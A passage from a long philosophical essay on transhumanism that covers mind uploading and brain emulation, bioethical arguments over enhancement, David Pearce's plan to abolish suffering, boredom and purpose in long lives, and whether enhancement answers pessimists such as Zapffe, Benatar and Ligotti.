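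Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to run a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. But the team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and Asimov Press notes that the model had five to ten times too few connections per neuron. In the terms used by Zanichelli and colleagues, it was far from an emulation of any person's brain.

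In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. However, the company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly a work in progress. Its brain model follows a real wiring map, but nobody had scanned the fly's body. In a statement quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg conceded that the team could not trace the actual motor neurons and had instead connected the brain's known movement signals to a ready-made virtual body. The engineers had therefore designed the last step from brain to behaviour themselves. The fly can flap its wings but cannot fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success.

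Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Asimov Press estimates that accurately emulating a fly-sized brain will take three to eight years, and a human brain a few decades. The fly forecast is believable because the fly's wiring has already been mapped. The human forecast depends on better recording methods, or a way to do without them, and on enormous sums of money.

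### Would the upload be conscious, and would it be you?

Someone who hopes to survive by uploading needs the upload to be conscious and to be the same person as the original. These are separate questions, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave both out of their technical assessment.

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known argument that an upload would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace all your neurons, one at a time, with electronic parts that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so your behaviour never changes. If you are no longer conscious at the end, your consciousness either vanished at a single step or faded along the way. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end consciousness. If your consciousness faded, there was a stage at which you sincerely reported vivid experiences but had only dim ones,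 although nothing was wrong with your reasoning. He finds that implausible too. He concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

The American philosopher John Searle imagined a similar operation in which the patient feels their sight going and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice say that everything looks normal. Chalmers can answer that wanting to cry out is a new thought, which the patient cannot have while every part does exactly what the old neuron would have done. That answer assumes that thoughts depend only on organisation, which Searle denied. The replacement argument makes it awkward to deny that the upload is conscious, but it does not settle whether any machine can be. It also assumes that the new parts copy everything relevant about a neuron, and neuroscientists do not yet know what is relevant.

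Gradual replacement also suggests that the upload would be you, because there is no moment at which one person ends and another begins, and people already survive the slow replacement of much of the matter in their bodies. Real brain mapping is not gradual, however, and starts with cutting up a dead brain.

The duplication objection to mind uploading starts with a scanner that does no harm. It reads your brain, a computer starts the copy, and you get up from the table. The copy remembers your childhood and is certain that it is you. But there are now two people, who could go on to lead different lives, and one person cannot be identical to two. The natural conclusion is that you are the one who got up. Now suppose the scanner had destroyed your brain. The copy would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see how your death could turn it into you. Destructive uploading then looks like death,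 followed by the creation of somebody who has your memories.

The objection shows only that having your memories and character is not enough to make something you, and the copy could still be conscious. A defender of uploading can reply that the copy is you as long as nobody else has as good a claim to be you, but then your survival depends on what happens to somebody else. The British philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that one person cannot become two, but he denied that identity is what matters. He thought people have reason to care that someone continues their memories, plans and character, and that it makes little difference whether that someone is strictly the same person.

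Gradual replacement has the same problem. If the surgeons kept every neuron they removed and reassembled the old brain, there would again be two candidates to be the original person, and the one with the original neurons would have a strong claim.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar advises people to refuse uploading because they cannot be sure that uploads would be conscious. People who upload lose everything if uploads are not conscious. People who refuse lose at most the difference between an uploaded life and a good biological one, which life extension might have made very long. His argument is weaker for someone who is about to die and so has little to lose by uploading.

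### The ethical dispute

Bostrom counts someone as posthuman if they have at least one general capacity far beyond the natural human range. Benjamin Ross's dissertation *Transhumanism* (2019) lists uploaded minds and people with extra memory circuits among the examples. Bostrom argues that at least some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for human beings. People already value health, understanding and the enjoyment of music, and he sees no reason why these should stop being valuable beyond the present human maximum.

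In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) address people who think that a safe way of raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good. They ask whether lowering everyone's intelligence would be good instead. Almost nobody thinks so. But anyone who opposes both changes is claiming that the present level is better than any level near it, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Opponents therefore need to explain why this would be so. Without an explanation, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are.

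Opponents might say that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution favours reproduction over happiness, and that it shaped us in conditions that no longer exist. Opponents might also say that adjusting would be difficult, but people would only have to adjust once, and the benefits would last. They might say that raising intelligence is risky, but more intelligent people might also be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters. Or they might say that we have no duty to create better-off people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord answer that people who already exist would benefit from cleverer doctors and inventors.

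A second version of the test combines these considerations in a story. A poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without any poisoning, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancement would be good in that case too.

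The test also applies to lifespan. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, but it also said it would not want to shorten present lifespans. Bostrom and Ord think the Council should have explained why both changes would be bad.

They do not claim that the test favours every enhancement. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would have drawbacks and no obvious benefit. They admit in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a peak is more likely to lie within a wide range than within a narrow one. Becoming posthuman would be such a change. A transhumanist can propose to get there in small steps and apply the test at each one, but the person judging the later steps would no longer have the values of the person who took the first.

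Ross uses the common label "bioconservatives" for opponents of enhancement. Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, argues in *The Case against Perfection* (2004) that parents should receive their children's talents as gifts. He thinks parents who choose those talents lose what he calls "openness to the unbidden", and that a society of such parents would lose some of its humility and its sympathy for the unlucky. Bostrom and Ord concede that his view may pass their test, because he seems to think that parents already control too much. Illness is also unbidden, but Sandel accepts medicine because it restores natural functions. Life extension makes it hard to separate medicine from enhancement in this way, since de Grey's therapies would restore the functions that an 80-year-old had at 40.

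Cruz, in *Bodily Alienation, Natality and Transhumanism*, makes the related criticism that the movement shows what Hannah Arendt described as resentment towards everything one has not made oneself. He quotes More's open letter telling Mother Nature that she did "a poor job with the human constitution". Cruz may be right about More's tone, but people can want to change their bodies without resenting them, as when someone who is grateful for their eyes wants their cataracts removed.

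The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that people need to see their lives as their own to direct, and that someone whose parents had chosen their genes might not be able to. They could not reject that choice the way a teenager can reject an upbringing. One reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, and that a child given a better memory would still be free to use it as they liked. Habermas could answer that genes chosen by parents are part of a plan for the child, while genes inherited by chance are not. His objection is therefore strongest against parents who design a child for a particular career, and it does not apply to adults who alter themselves.

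The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama has called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. He thinks that people have equal rights because they share a human essence, and that enhancement could destroy this basis for equality. But people already differ widely in intelligence and strength without losing their equal rights, and Bostrom has argued that human and posthuman dignity are compatible. These points rebut Fukuyama's claim about the basis of equality, but there is still a political danger that the enhanced would refuse to treat everyone else as equals, particularly if only the rich could afford enhancement. Bostrom and Ord recommend public provision of enhancements, and point out that few people would have banned reading when only elites could learn it.

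Agar accepts moderate enhancement and objects only to the radical kind. He argues that much of what people value, including their friendships, their sports and their pride in difficult work, depends on having roughly human abilities. A being thousands of times more intelligent might have excellent things of its own and no interest in these, so people who became posthuman would lose what they now care about most. Bostrom and Ord compare radical enhancement with growing up, which changes children profoundly and which nobody regards as bad for them. But parents know from experience that adult life can be good, and children grow up among people who are already living it, whereas the first posthumans would have nobody to tell them what they were giving up.

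## Plans to abolish suffering, and the problem of what to live for afterwards

David Pearce thinks that people could gain eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superintelligence without becoming much happier than hunter-gatherers were. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) therefore proposed redesigning the parts of the brain that produce mood. He wanted to end all unpleasant experience, first in humans and then in all other animals that can feel, over the next thousand years or so.

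### The hedonic set point

Pearce starts from the hedonic set point, the level of mood a person tends to return to after good or bad events. Feedback in the nervous system dampens strong feelings, so lottery winners and newly-weds soon feel roughly as they did before. He explains boredom the same way, and thinks most people would be bored or depressed from time to time even in the Garden of Eden. Evolution favoured such feelings because discontented animals left more offspring. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk on his website HedWeb, he concludes that neither economic growth nor political reform can lift people above a genetic ceiling.

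Twin studies support part of this. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from their genes, by doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (Lykken and Tellegen, 1996) estimated the heritability of well-being at 44 to 52 per cent, and higher for the part that is stable over time. *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components* (Bartels, 2015) pooled studies of 55,974 people and found 36 per cent. Long-term studies tend to give higher figures than single surveys, as one would expect if people have stable baselines. *Living happily ever after* (de Vries, Middeldorp and Bartels, 2026) used the Netherlands Twin Register and found a heritability of 46 to 61 per cent for staying mentally healthy and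 satisfied over 8 to 20 years.

Most twin studies compare people within a single country, so these figures do not show that circumstances hardly matter. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, simulated twins in 157 countries, using each country's real average and spread of well-being. Within countries, they set the correlations at 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 38 per cent. When they pooled the countries, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.34. Heritability fell to 2 × (0.50 − 0.34), or 32 per cent, and the share of variation in well-being explained by twins' shared surroundings rose from zero to 18 per cent.

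National averages in surveys of life satisfaction run from about 2.4 out of 10 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. Pearce could reply that people answering these surveys judge their lives rather than report their moods. Even so, a gap of more than five points is hard to reconcile with his claim that outward improvements make little difference.

His most striking evidence is Jo Cameron, a Scottish former teacher who, at 66, needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful hand operation. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) reported in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* that she rated her pain 0 out of 10 and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She has a common genetic variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like substance called anandamide, and she lacks a stretch of DNA near the FAAH gene. Her blood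 contained 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four people the team compared her with. Her son, who lacks the same stretch but does not have the variant, is partly insensitive to pain.

Cameron shows that someone can live a full life with very little distress, but nobody knows how to produce another person like her. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of the Far Out Initiative, a group that hoped to copy her biology, mentions a Twitter user who searched the UK Biobank, a large British health database, and found a few other people with her combination of mutations, none of whom was unusually resistant to pain. The group has since dropped its plan. The Far Out Initiative's *An Update [May/3/2026], Companion to The Paradise Engineering Manifesto and The Correction* (2026) says that a Pfizer drug raised anandamide about tenfold without relieving arthritis pain, and that Cameron's whole brain developed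 under altered chemistry, which no treatment could recreate in an adult. The group now hopes to calm particular brain circuits with ultrasound, and is raising money for preliminary work.

Choosing embryos for ordinary happiness genes would not achieve much either, because the known variants explain only 1 to 2 per cent of the differences in well-being between people. Twin studies show that genes influence where people fall within the present human range of mood, but Pearce wants to move everyone far above that range.

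### Replacing pain with gradients

Pearce considers three ways to abolish suffering. The most direct is to put electrodes in the brain's reward system. Rats that can stimulate themselves this way by pressing a lever will do so for days, neglecting food and sleep. But people in constant bliss would stop responding to their surroundings and would not want to raise children. Drugs might work better. In the early 1950s, tuberculosis patients who took iproniazid became unexpectedly cheerful, and did not need increasing doses to stay cheerful. But Pearce regards drugs as a stopgap, and would rather edit genes so that children are born with a high set point for mood. His models are hyperthymic people, who are nearly always happy but remain energetic and responsive to events.

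He wants moods to keep rising and falling, because people use these changes as information about what is good or bad for them. In an interview with Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he imagined replacing today's range of −10 to +10 with one of +70 to +100. A simpler version adds 20 points to every conscious state:

| State | Mood now | Mood after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on a hot stove | −9 | +11 |
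| Mourning a friend | −7 | +13 |
| Ordinary afternoon | +1 | +21 |
| Best day of one's life | +10 | +30 |
| Dreamless sleep | 0 | 0 |

Taking a hand off the stove improves a person's mood by 10 points both before and after the change. Anyone who picks the option with the best expected mood will also make the same choices as before, even when they gamble. An even chance of +10 or −6 averages +2, which is better than a certain +1. After the change the averages are +22 and +21, so the gamble is still better. People could keep preferring Mozart to Beethoven by the same margin.

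Choices about unconsciousness would change, because dreamless sleep would still be at zero. A patient facing an hour at −8 has good reason to want a general anaesthetic, but if that hour were at +12, the anaesthetic would deprive them of a pleasant experience. No conscious state would feel bad enough to make unconsciousness preferable, although people would still have reason to leave a worse state for a better one.

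A mood scale that stays above zero can carry the same information as one that goes below it, but people might not act on that information with the same urgency. That depends on whether the brain responds only to differences in mood or also to how bad a state feels in itself. Evidence from hyperthymic people does not settle the question, because they still feel pain and are sometimes sad.

### Protection, grief and consent

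Pain protects people partly by forcing them to pay attention to it. Cameron often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury, and many children born without any sense of pain die young. These cases count less against Pearce than they seem to, because these people lack the pain signal, while he would keep it and change how it feels. People who notice pain but don't mind it much are a closer comparison. More of them survive childhood, but Astral Codex Ten remarks that someone may have to persuade a small child with this condition not to put her hands on a stove.

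In an updated version of his talk, Pearce (2026) replies that any distinctive feeling could warn of injury if it reliably moved people to act. Nobody has tested whether a drop from +21 to +11 would be enough. A person at +11 would still feel better than on the best day of their present life, and might be slow to move their hand away from harm. Pearce has also suggested leaving the unpleasant work to implants and robots, which could detect and respond to damage without feeling anything.

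He often compares his project with anaesthesia, which also had opponents. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* cites a claim in an 1847 medical journal that pain was vital to surgery. But a medical team looks after an anaesthetised patient's body for a few hours, whereas someone who never felt pain would have to look after their own for a lifetime.

Grief is a harder case, because its unpleasantness may be part of what people value in it. After her first husband killed himself, Cameron was back at work the day after the funeral. "I'm not being cold," she said. "Horrible things happen." She was known for her kindness to difficult pupils, and she cries at sad films. If love means wanting to be with someone and wanting their life to go well, her example suggests that love can survive without much capacity for misery.

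Many people believe that the death of someone they love ought to hurt. They would think that a widow who felt happier than anyone alive today had not fully taken in her loss. Pearce told Raal that happiness makes life feel meaningful and that depression takes that meaning away. This is a good reason to expect that the people he describes would find their lives meaningful, but it doesn't answer the objection that the widow's feelings would not fit her loss. To answer it, Pearce has to say either that people are wrong to want grief to hurt, or that ending suffering is worth losing the fit between feelings and events.

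He expects parents to bring the change about, since most of them would choose a cheerful child if they could. He answers the objection that children cannot consent by saying that parents already choose a child's language and religion, and that the same objection would forbid them to correct inherited diseases. But a doctor who corrects a disease aims for a state of health that billions of people already have, whereas giving a child an entirely new system of motivation would be an experiment, and the child might pass the changes on to later generations.

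Pearce also hosts a critique by an anonymous academic, *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*. The critic suspects that Pearce limits his aim to "involuntary" suffering mainly for tactical reasons, because the threat of compulsion would turn people against him. Francis Fukuyama fears that rulers could use mood technology to pacify their subjects. Pearce answers that cheerful people are harder to dominate than depressed ones, but the critic points out that a regime could allow drugs that make people docile and ban those that raise their self-esteem. The critic would prefer an "Abolitionism light" that ends despair and unbearable suffering and leaves milder pains alone. This would remove the worst suffering, and nobody would first have to prove that people can live without any pain.

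### Wild animals

Pearce extends the plan to animals. He hopes that cheap laboratory-grown meat will end factory farming. Wild animals also starve, fall ill and are eaten alive in enormous numbers, so he would control their populations with contraception and edit predators' genes so that they no longer hunt. He would spread some of the changes with gene drives, which pass a gene to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. This lets a gene spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the animals survive.

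Bostrom has some sympathy with the aim. In a footnote quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), he imagines an advanced civilisation arriving on Earth and insisting on preserving the human ecosystem "in its natural splendor", including its murderous psychopaths. People would not accept that as a reason to let humans suffer, and it is no better as a reason to let gazelles suffer.

The practical objections are much stronger. Pearce has estimated that looking after all 500,000 African elephants would cost two to three billion dollars a year, or $4,000 to $6,000 each, though the anonymous critic notes that he gives no source. Unlike most animals, elephants are large, few and slow to breed. If engineers removed the predators from an ecosystem, the contraception would have to keep working indefinitely, and any failure could leave the former prey to multiply and starve. Gene drives can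 cross borders, and one that had unexpected effects would be hard to recall. Pearce now calls this a century-scale project, accepts that adequate ecological models do not yet exist, and wants contained tests before any release. His argument supports that research, but does not yet support attempts to redesign an ecosystem.

### Williams on the tedium of immortality

Raising everyone's mood would not give them anything to do. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people would run out of things to live for if they lived long enough. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She is 342 years old, and an elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three centuries. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies.

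Williams distinguished desires that matter only if a person is going to be alive anyway, such as the desire for a warm meal, from categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. Categorical desires give people a reason to go on living, and he thought death was bad for people when it prevented them from fulfilling those desires. But he also thought an endless life posed a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to her and mean something to her will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing, she may one day care about nothing she cares about now, and she has little reason to want that future life.

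The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures are repeatable. People don't permanently tire of good food, music, sex or friendship if they spread them out. The other half of the dilemma is also less severe than it looks. A woman of 60 may share few of the aims she had at 10, but she is usually glad she grew up, because each change made sense to her at the time. Even if eternity would exhaust anyone's desires, a thousand years might not, and people who had had enough could stop extending their lives, as Elina does.

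Pearce would treat boredom as another feedback mechanism that engineers could switch off, which would also end the emptiness that Schopenhauer expected to follow satisfaction. But Williams thought boredom could be a way of perceiving that nothing around us is worth our attention, in which case someone who could no longer be bored might stop noticing this.

### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

Yudkowsky took up the question in his essays on "Fun Theory", written in 2008 and 2009. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to love carving table legs and has made more than 162,000 of them. The man is perfectly happy, but Yudkowsky finds this a horrifying way to spend eternity. He wants to keep boredom, because people without it could repeat a single best moment for ever.

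Yudkowsky then has to show that new things would not run out. Learning is fun, but nobody can have the same insight for the first time twice. He proposes that people become more intelligent as they go. Human beings can enjoy vastly more kinds of challenge than chimpanzees, and he expects each further increase in intelligence to open up more challenges than a person could exhaust at the previous level. Mathematics, at least, cannot run out. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest time a computer program of a given size can run before it stops. No single method solves it for every size, so mathematicians will always have harder cases that require new ideas.

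Resources may still limit how long a good life can last. Yudkowsky reasons that if such a life had to improve so fast that it needed exponentially more computing power, even a whole galaxy's resources would sustain it for only some thousands of years. He also accepts the half of Williams's dilemma in which people change. If they change gradually and for reasons they endorse, he can give the same answer as the woman of 60, though by the end they might have less in common with their former selves than she has with a child.

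He is more cautious than Pearce about pain. He would get rid of the kinds that crush people or serve no purpose and make pleasures stronger, but he is unsure whether to abolish the rest. He also worries that people would become minor characters in their own world if superintelligent machines did everything important. He would rather have machines change the background conditions of life, for example by preventing disasters, and leave people to solve their own problems. This protects purpose only as long as people agree to limit what the machines do, and few would agree if the problem were a child's cancer.

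### Deep Utopia

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that nobody limits what the machines do. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, most earlier utopias were "shallow" because their citizens still had illness and scarcity but dealt with them better. Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do in a "solved world", where they have no practical problems and can redesign their own minds.

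Losing paid work is the lesser difficulty, which he calls shallow redundancy. Children, students, aristocrats and retired people have often lived well without jobs, and education could prepare everyone for a life of leisure. Deep redundancy would also remove the practical reasons for many leisure activities. A pill or tiny robots could keep people fitter than exercise does, and a machine could write knowledge straight into their brains without any need for study. People enjoy choosing things for their homes, but a machine that knew their tastes would choose better. Even parents might find that a robot looked after their children more patiently and skilfully than they could.

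Bostrom treats boredom and purpose separately. Technology could remove the feeling of boredom, as Pearce expects, but a life might still be boring in the sense that nothing interesting happened in it. He points out that novelty already declines steeply in ordinary lives. An adult is unlikely to make a discovery as big as a baby's discovery that objects still exist when out of sight. People tolerate this decline and could slow it by enlarging their minds.

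Against the wider worry that nothing would be worth doing, he offers five defences:

- Pleasure: people could feel wonderful all the time.
- Texture of experience: they could fill their minds with beauty, understanding and love, so that their pleasure was not empty.
- Activity for its own sake: they could dance or explore without needing a result.
- Artificial purpose: they could set themselves goals that only their own effort can achieve, such as climbing a mountain without mechanical help.
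- Social and cultural ties: they could do things that matter only because a particular person does them, such as keeping a promise or honouring their ancestors.

Pleasure and rich experience address the fear that life would be dreary, but someone could have both without doing anything. Artificial goals give people a reason to act, though a climber who can call a rescue drone at any moment knows that the danger is optional. Bostrom suggests that people could bind themselves to a goal or alter their brains to care about it more, which would strengthen their motivation without making the goal more necessary. His best answer to redundancy is social ties. If a woman wants her brother at her wedding, no machine can attend in his place. Such purposes would last as long as people cared about one another.

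The review on Calum Chace's website argues that a solved world is unlikely ever to arrive, because each solution so far has revealed new problems. But machines could make human effort unnecessary long before every problem is solved, by solving the new ones better than people do. Computers have outplayed the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet millions of people still enjoy the game because they want to play it and to beat one another. Surgeons would have less reason to continue, because the purpose of an operation is to make the patient well, and the patient would be right to choose a machine that operated better.

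## Whether re-engineering human beings would answer the pessimist

Most people who object to redesigning human beings think something in human life is worth protecting. Pessimists see much less in it to protect, and in 2021 the Norwegian philosopher Ole Martin Moen argued that they should therefore be the most eager supporters of enhancement. He also argued that the prospect of enhancement gives them a reason to reject antinatalism.

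### Moen's argument from a bad baseline

Moen identifies three premises behind Zapffe's advice to stop having children. The first is that human lives contain so much suffering and so little happiness that they tend not to be worth living. The second is that only extinction can end this suffering, because it comes from human nature and not from the way people organise society. The third, which Zapffe assumed without stating, is that it is wrong to create a life that one cannot reasonably expect to be worth living. Moen compares people to the pieces in a game. Social reformers change the rules, but Zapffe thinks the problem lies in the pieces, which enhancement tries to change.

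Moen argues that the less happy people are, the stronger the reasons to make them happier. Raising a wretched life to a given level does more good than raising a fairly good life to that level. The argument assumes that the technology brings everyone up to a fixed standard. If it instead added 20 points to everyone's mood, everyone would gain the same amount, and a bad enough life would still be bad.

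Pessimism also weakens the usual objections to enhancement. Some critics think doctors may treat illness but should not try to improve on health. That distinction depends on a healthy baseline, and on Zapffe's view the normal human condition, with its dread and anxiety, is already a kind of sickness. Other critics accuse supporters of enhancement of refusing to accept anything less than perfection, but someone who only wants to make life worth living is asking for much less.

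Moen argues that even the risk of wiping out humanity gives a follower of Zapffe no reason to reject enhancement. Suppose that life as it is now has a value of −10, extinction has a value of 0 and successful enhancement has a value of +20. If an attempt can end only in success or extinction, its average result lies between 0 and +20 whatever the odds, which is better than −10.

The calculation leaves out the wishes of people who are already alive. Benatar thinks it would have been better never to have created them, but that they now have an interest in continuing to live, so a pessimist can still object to gambling with their lives. The calculation also omits the possibility that an attempt could fail and leave people alive but worse off than before.

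Moen's argument does not support everything transhumanists want. On Zapffe's view, people suffer because they understand too much, so raising their intelligence would by itself make them suffer more. If their lives are not worth living, longer lives would add to the harm. Kurzweil's extra layers of neocortex and de Grey's therapies would therefore make matters worse unless someone also improved people's moods. The argument mainly supports Pearce's project and supports the others only indirectly, for instance because cleverer scientists might find out sooner how to end misery.

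Zapffe had little interest in such plans. When the philosopher Herman Tønnessen raised life extension with him, Zapffe dismissed technology as mostly a distraction whose benefits shrink quickly. A farmer who goes from two acres to four, he thought, is at least as pleased as one who goes from 200 to 400. In *On the Tragic* (1941) he mentioned the idea, from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, of using genetics to remove people's need for meaning, but he called it a curiosity because there was so little science behind it. Moen replies that biotechnology, unlike more land, might change people themselves. The lack of science is a reason to doubt that enhancement will come soon, but Moen's claim is about whether it would be good, just as people can favour open borders without expecting any government to open them.

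Moen thinks that if enhancement worked, Zapffe would have no argument left against having children. But this applies only to children born once the technology exists. Other people would have to be born in the meantime to develop it, and Zapffe said in *Fragments of an Interview* (1959), "No future triumph or metamorphosis can justify the pitiful blighting of a human being." Antinatalists could try to avoid this problem by having no children and extending their own lives until the technology arrived, with anyone who no longer wanted to live free to die. Uploading would not help them if an upload is a new person rather than a continuation of the old one, because making an upload would then be a kind of procreation.

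### Testing the pessimists' arguments

Suppose enhancement works as well as anyone hopes, so that nobody ages or falls ill, moods range from good to superb, and people never run out of things they want to do. This would answer some of the pessimists' arguments but not others.

| Argument | Would the best imaginable enhancement answer it? |
|---|---|
| Zapffe: people understand more than they can bear | Yes, unless their new calm is a way of evading the truth |
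| Schopenhauer: desire brings suffering | Yes, if people can want things without feeling a painful lack |
| Schopenhauer: no happiness makes up for anyone's anguish | For future lives, but past anguish would still count against the world |
| Hartmann: hope in progress is the last illusion | Yes, if the new pleasures did not fade |
| Benatar: any harm makes a life not worth starting | Only if the life contained nothing bad at all |
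| Benatar: lives are much worse than people think | Yes, unless he raised the standard for a life worth starting |

Schopenhauer's main argument depends on whether anyone can want something without suffering from the lack of it. In an online forum thread with Pfhorrest and Olivier5, Pearce says that he always wants to beat his chess program and always loses, but that this never makes him suffer unless his mood is already dark. He adds that the happiest people tend to have the most desires, while people with depression often lack motivation. If desire itself caused suffering, one would expect the opposite. He also says that wanting and liking depend on different chemical systems in the brain, and that either can change without the other.

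Schopenhauer could reply that losing at chess hardly matters to Pearce, while a mother whose child is missing suffers because she wants the child to come home. Her case shows that strong desires cause pain in people as they are now, but not that they would do so in every possible creature. No technology can change the fact that anyone who wants something does not yet have it, but Schopenhauer's argument also requires that not having it must feel bad. He could define suffering as any urge to change one's situation. Even people at +80 would then suffer all the time, but suffering of that kind would no longer be an obvious reason to avoid life.

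His principle that nothing makes up for anguish is harder to answer. If nobody ever suffered again, the principle would give people no reason to stop having children, but the misery of everyone who lived earlier would still count against the world as a whole. Someone who accepted the principle could, without contradiction, support enhancement, have children and wish that the world had never existed.

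Hartmann would have recognised Pearce's thousand-year plan as an example of the third illusion, in which people look for happiness in the world's future. Hartmann's evidence was that people had got used to every earlier improvement. Pearce agrees, but he proposes to change the tendency to get used to things, which earlier improvements such as railways left unchanged. Hartmann could still predict that more intelligent beings would recognise that their striving rests on illusions. This would matter less than it seems, because he himself held that pleasure resting on an illusion is still pleasure. Calling the hope an illusion amounts to predicting that it will fail as earlier hopes did, and a population that stayed happy for centuries would prove that prediction wrong.

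Benatar's asymmetry is the hardest argument for technology to answer. On his view, it would be better not to start a life of a thousand superb years that included one pinprick. If a life contained nothing bad, never existing would be no better, and creating that life would be permissible, though no one would have a reason to create it for the new person's sake. Parents would have to be confident in advance that the life would contain nothing bad, and even people who cannot feel pain can die in accidents. Benatar thinks that death can harm people by depriving them of good things, so a painless life cut short would also contain a harm. Anyone who defends creating such lives therefore has to reject the asymmetry.

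### Ligotti on transhumanism

Few pessimists have discussed transhumanism directly. The American horror writer Thomas Ligotti does so for about twelve pages in *The Conspiracy against the Human Race* (2010). He believes that consciousness is the source of all horrors, that the self and free will are illusions, and that only extinction can end human suffering. Jacob Baker's *The Horror of (Mormon) Transhumanism*, a 2016 talk to Mormon transhumanists, describes Ligotti's main complaint as a lack of grounds for optimism. Believing that humanity will survive and improve feels good, and people may need to believe it, but the feeling is no evidence that it is true.

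This is a fair complaint against writers who treat a good future as assured, but it does not address the claim that enhancement would be good if it worked. Moen's argument does not depend on optimism, because it starts from the assumption that life is dreadful.

An online review, *“The Conspiracy against the Human Race,” by Thomas Ligotti*, discusses two more of his criticisms and argues that he does not understand transhumanism. Ligotti compares human beings to puppets that believe they move themselves, and he seems to think that determinism makes creating a new humanity impossible or paradoxical. But a treatment can work whether or not anyone freely chose it. Insulin still lowers a patient's blood sugar even if the doctor's decision to prescribe it has causes that go back before her birth. A better argument would be that people will build their evolved drives into whatever they design.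 They might strengthen their attachment to life without making life any better. This would be a reason to be careful about which changes people choose, whether or not one believes in free will.

Ligotti also claims that transhumanists have never confronted the idea that extinction is preferable to enhancement. The reviewer cites Pearce's plan to abolish suffering and Yudkowsky's Fun Theory as counterexamples, but only Pearce is a good one. He has argued with antinatalists at length, whereas Yudkowsky asks how a very long life could stay enjoyable, which assumes that people should go on living. The reviewer adds that Ligotti neglects the possibility of engineering suffering away. That would be very difficult, but no harder than persuading everyone on Earth to stop having children.

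### Whether engineered contentment is suppression

Ligotti's view of emotion poses a more serious challenge. He writes that people can live "falsely as pawns of affect" or "factually as depressives" (quoted by the forum user schopenhauer1, 2021, in *Quotes from Thomas Ligotti's Conspiracy Against the Human Race*). He means that emotions make things seem important, and that depressed people see correctly that there is nothing to do and nowhere to go. If he is right, raising everyone's mood would take them further from the truth. A follower of Zapffe could similarly object that engineered contentment would be another way to keep the facts out of mind, alongside isolation, anchoring and distraction.

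Moen answers that if suffering is the problem, reducing it reduces the problem. A painkiller doesn't mend a broken leg, because the pain is only a symptom of the injury. But in a story from Zapffe's *The Last Messiah*, a hunter feels such kinship with the animals that he cannot shoot, and he is later found dead by the waterhole. His despair is a large part of what has gone wrong, and he would be better off if he could feel the kinship without the despair.

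Suppression, in Zapffe's sense, involves limiting what one is conscious of, and being in a better mood need not do this. A cheerful historian can know as much about famine as a gloomy one. Ligotti's comparison is also unfair, because depression too is a brain state that affects how things seem. The feeling that nothing matters is no more a direct perception of the facts than the feeling that everything does. Lovecraft eZine's *This Inscrutable Light* adds that nobody can disagree with Ligotti without seeming to prove his point, which is also a weakness of Zapffe's theory.

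However, Pearce concedes a point to the pessimists in his exchange with Pfhorrest and colleagues. He says that any mind that glimpsed even a fraction of the world's suffering would become psychotic, which is very close to Zapffe's own premise. He doubts that posthumans will try to understand suffering with any real empathy, and imagines that they might never think about our era, leaving unconscious machines to make sure that suffering never returned. Such people would know less than we do about something as important as suffering. Their ignorance would harm nobody if all suffering were over, but while any remained, it could stop them from noticing someone who needed help.

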